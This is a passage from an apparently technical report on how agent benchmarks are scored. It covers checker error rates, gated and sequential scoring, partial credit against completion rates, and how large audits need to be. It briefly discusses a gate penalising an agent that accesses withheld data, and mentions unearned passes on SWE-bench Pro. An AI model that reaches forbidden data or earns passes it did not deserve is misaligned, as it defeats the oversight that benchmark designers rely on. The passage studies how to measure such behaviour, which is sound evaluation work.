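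The location of the errors matters for the same reason. One percent of OSWorld 2.0's checkpoints is about 29. If 29 checkers always rejected a particular agent's valid work, that agent's highest possible completion rate would depend on where they were:

| Location of the 29 faulty checkers | Tasks the agent could complete |
|---|---|
| All in two tasks | 106 of 108 |
| Scattered at random | about 82 of 108 |
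| Each in a different task | 79 of 108 |

Repeating the attempts wouldn't help if the agent took the same route each time, because the same checkers would reject it again.

The leaderboard provides a rough upper limit on these errors. Claude Opus 5 completed 44.33% of the tasks in its best entry, so unless some of those passes were false positives, its perfect runs must pass at least that often. If errors were independent and evenly spread, b could be at most about 3% for this agent. The average could be higher if errors were concentrated, and other agents may take routes that the checkers reject more often.

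### Additive, sequential and gated scoring

OpenComputer and OSWorld 2.0 use *additive* scoring, in which each checkpoint adds its own points to the score regardless of the results at other checkpoints. An error at one checkpoint therefore changes the score only by that checkpoint's weight.

Under *sequential* scoring, a checkpoint earns credit only if all the earlier ones have passed. This blocks most unearned credit, but a false negative removes the points for that checkpoint and all later ones. A perfect run gets zero if the first checker wrongly rejects the agent's work.

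*Gated* scoring adds a condition for receiving credit. For example, an expense claim with the wrong total gets no credit. The effect depends heavily on how accurately the checker tests that condition.

The table compares these rules and binary completion for 27 equally weighted checkpoints, one of which is the gate, assuming independent errors with a = 10% and b = 1%.

| Rule | Expected score of a perfect run | Expected score with no real progress |
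|---|---|---|
| Additive | 99% | 10% |
| Additive with one gate | 98% | 1.3% |
| Sequential | 87% | 0.4% |
| Binary completion | 76% | almost 0% |

One gate removes most of the unearned credit and lowers the average score of perfect runs by only one point, but one perfect run in a hundred scores zero. Even when the checker is right, a gate also gives zero to an agent that did everything except meet the gated condition. A gate therefore makes sense when the rest of the work has little value without that condition, or when a violation makes the score meaningless.

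DMAIC-Bench uses a gate of the second kind. Its agents analyse industrial data in stages, and the result of one analysis determines whether the next would be valid. A program called the data steward holds back some of the data until the agent has declared that the conditions for using it are met. Peng and colleagues calculate the reward as

reward = H × (1 − U) × I

H is the harmonic mean of four measures: the share of required methods the agent used, the share of its methods that were appropriate, the accuracy of its numbers, and the share of its decisions about what to do next that were correct. U is a penalty between 0 and 1 for violating statistical assumptions. I is the gate, which is 0 if the agent accessed withheld data and 1 otherwise.

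The harmonic mean also makes errors lower the score more. If three measures are 1 and a faulty checker lowers the fourth from 1 to 0.2, H falls to 0.5, while an ordinary average would fall only to 0.8.

The steward's logs recorded no unauthorised access in any reported run, so the gate changed no scores. These runs can't show whether the gate would catch an agent that reached the data. Testing that would require a run in which an agent deliberately accesses the data.

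DMAIC-Bench scores early stopping partly in sequence. An agent that correctly stops after a failed check gets credit for the valid steps up to that point. If the agent instead runs the forbidden analysis, the scorer marks the decision as wrong even if the final report ignores the result. Experts reviewed the reports from 32 sampled failures to stop or change course and found that 17 relied on the invalid evidence, while the other 15 withheld the result or used an acceptable alternative.

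Whether those 15 verdicts are false negatives depends on what the checkpoint stands for. They are correct if it means "the agent didn't run the forbidden analysis" and wrong if it means "the report is sound". The choice has a large effect on the findings:

| Type of decision | Correct by the execution record | Correct by expert review of the report |
|---|---|---|
| The agent should continue | 90% | 75% |
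| The agent should stop or change course | 17% | 50% |

The two types of decision differ by 73 points under the first standard and 25 under the second. In DMAIC-Bench, every reference solution scores 1.000 and an agent that does nothing scores 0.000, but neither test covers the disputed attempts.

### What partial credit adds and hides

If a completed task always earns full marks, the average score on the unfinished tasks is

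(partial score − completion rate) / (1 − completion rate)

The last column below applies this formula to results from *OSWORLD 2.0* and from Wei and colleagues:

| Agent | Partial score | Completion | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OSWorld 2.0** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions at once | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5, several actions at once | 49.5% | 13.0% | 42% |
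| Claude Opus 4.8, one action at a time | 49.3% | 18.5% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action at a time | 49.1% | 13.9% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions at once | 48.9% | 18.2% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action at a time | 41.5% | 8.3% | 36% |
| **OpenComputer** | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.4% | 68.3% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 64.4% | 34% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.7% | 58.8% | 29% |

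On OpenComputer, GPT-5.4's completion rate is only 4 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.6's, but GPT-5.4 gets much further on the tasks it doesn't finish. Their partial-credit scores therefore differ much more than their completion rates, which is useful to know for someone who plans to correct an agent's unfinished work.

On OSWorld 2.0, partial credit hides a difference instead. Opus 4.7 gets almost the same partial score whether or not it can send several actions at once, but it completes about five more tasks when it can, though some of that difference may be chance. Across the six OSWorld 2.0 rows, the best completion rate is about 2.5 times the worst, while the best partial score is only 1.3 times the worst.

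Checker errors of the size used above would explain little of the narrow range of partial scores. With J = 0.88, the observed spread of 13.3 points corresponds to a true spread of 15.1. Completion rates are more sensitive to checker errors. If the checker wrongly rejected 1% of valid checkpoints, independently of one another, and produced no false positives, Opus 4.8's 20.6% would correspond to a true completion rate of about 27%. A completion rate on OpenComputer would fall less with the same errors, because a perfect run has only 6.9 checks to pass on average and would pass them all 93% of the time.

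Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, rescored stored attempts from three benchmarks. They kept every individual verdict and changed only the rule for combining them:

| Benchmark | Checks per task | All checks pass | At least half pass | Average share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab (legal work) | 60.2 | 0.2% | 30.3% | 29.3% |
| TheAgentCompany | 3.1 | 15.1% | 35.2% | 34.0% |
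| τ²-bench | 1.5 | 80.0% | 98.5% | 89.2% |

The agents ranked in almost the same order under the strict rule and the average, with rank correlations of at least 0.975. But HarveyAI-Lab had only five agents and τ²-bench seven, and Krsteski and colleagues warn against generalising from so few agents. Agents of very different ability will keep their order under most rules, but close rivals such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 may switch places.

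HarveyAI-Lab's completion rate of 0.2% may also reflect errors by its model judge. If a task has 60 independent checks and the judge wrongly fails correct work on each check 2% of the time, 70% of perfect attempts would be marked incomplete. On this benchmark, 8.2% of attempts passed at least 80% of their checks but not all of them. Krsteski and colleagues didn't recheck every task, so we can't tell from their data how many of these attempts were complete.

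A run's completion rate can't exceed its partial score, but it can be far lower. OpenAI published only one OSWorld 2.0 figure for GPT-6 Astra, 72.6%, which Steel.dev lists as a partial score. From that figure alone, the completion rate could be anywhere from zero to 72.6%. The two metrics can also rank systems differently. On Steel.dev's list, Simular's agent Sai has a higher partial score than Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 (73.0% versus 66.9%) but completes fewer of the tasks (28.25% versus 32.0%). The two runs used different software, so they don't establish which system is better.

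### How large an audit has to be

An audit can find no errors even when the error rate is substantial. If the true rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for e gives a 95% upper confidence bound of roughly 3/n on the error rate. If an audit of 60 cases finds no errors, this bound is about 5%.

A false-negative rate of 5% may be acceptable for a partial score, where it lowers a perfect run's score by 5 points on average. It is far too high for binary completion, because a perfect run with 27 independent checkpoints would pass only 25% of the time. Showing that the rate is at most 1% takes about 300 test cases with no false negatives.

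An audit of 300 checkpoints for false negatives needs 300 that the agent satisfied, because a false negative can occur only on a satisfied checkpoint. False positives can occur only on unsatisfied ones. If an agent satisfied 90% of its checkpoints, a random sample of 300 would include about 30 unsatisfied ones. Even if the checkers got all 30 right, a false-positive rate of nearly 10% would remain plausible. A designer who wants to estimate both rates has to sample satisfied and unsatisfied checkpoints separately.

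Related errors within an attempt also reduce the effective sample size. If m checkpoints come from each attempt and the correlation between their errors is ρ, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If reviewers label ten checkpoints from each of 30 attempts and the within-attempt correlation is 0.3, the 300 labels give about as much information as 81 independent ones. Taking fewer checkpoints from more attempts gives more information per label, but reviewers then have to read more trajectories.

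Audits of failed runs need another conversion. Dong and colleagues found that the checkers had wrongly rejected 8 of 57 failed OSWorld runs, or 14%. This is the share of failures that were wrong, whereas the false-negative rate is the share of successful runs that the checkers rejected. Applying the 14% to two invented agents with 100 runs each, and assuming that all their passes are sound, gives very different rates:

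| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 80 | 20 |
| Failures | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong failures (14%) | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Runs that really succeeded | 82.8 | 31.2 |
| False-negative rate | 3.4% | 35.9% |

The weak agent's true success rate would be more than 30%, compared with its reported 20%, while the strong agent's would barely change. In practice, the two agents are unlikely to have the same share of failures that were scored wrongly, because a weak agent usually has many more genuine failures. The 14% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 25%, which gives the strong agent a false-negative rate between 1.8% and 5.9%.

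Audits of passing runs need the same care, because the share of passes that are wrong differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of unsuccessful runs that pass. If 10% of the strong agent's 80 passes were wrong and all its failures were correct, 8 of its 28 unsuccessful runs would have passed, a false-positive rate of 29%. If 10% of the weak agent's 20 passes were wrong, the rate would be 2 of 82, or 2.4%. The violation and unearned-pass rates that Luo and colleagues report for SWE-bench Pro are also shares of passes, so they can't be used directly as a in the correction formula.
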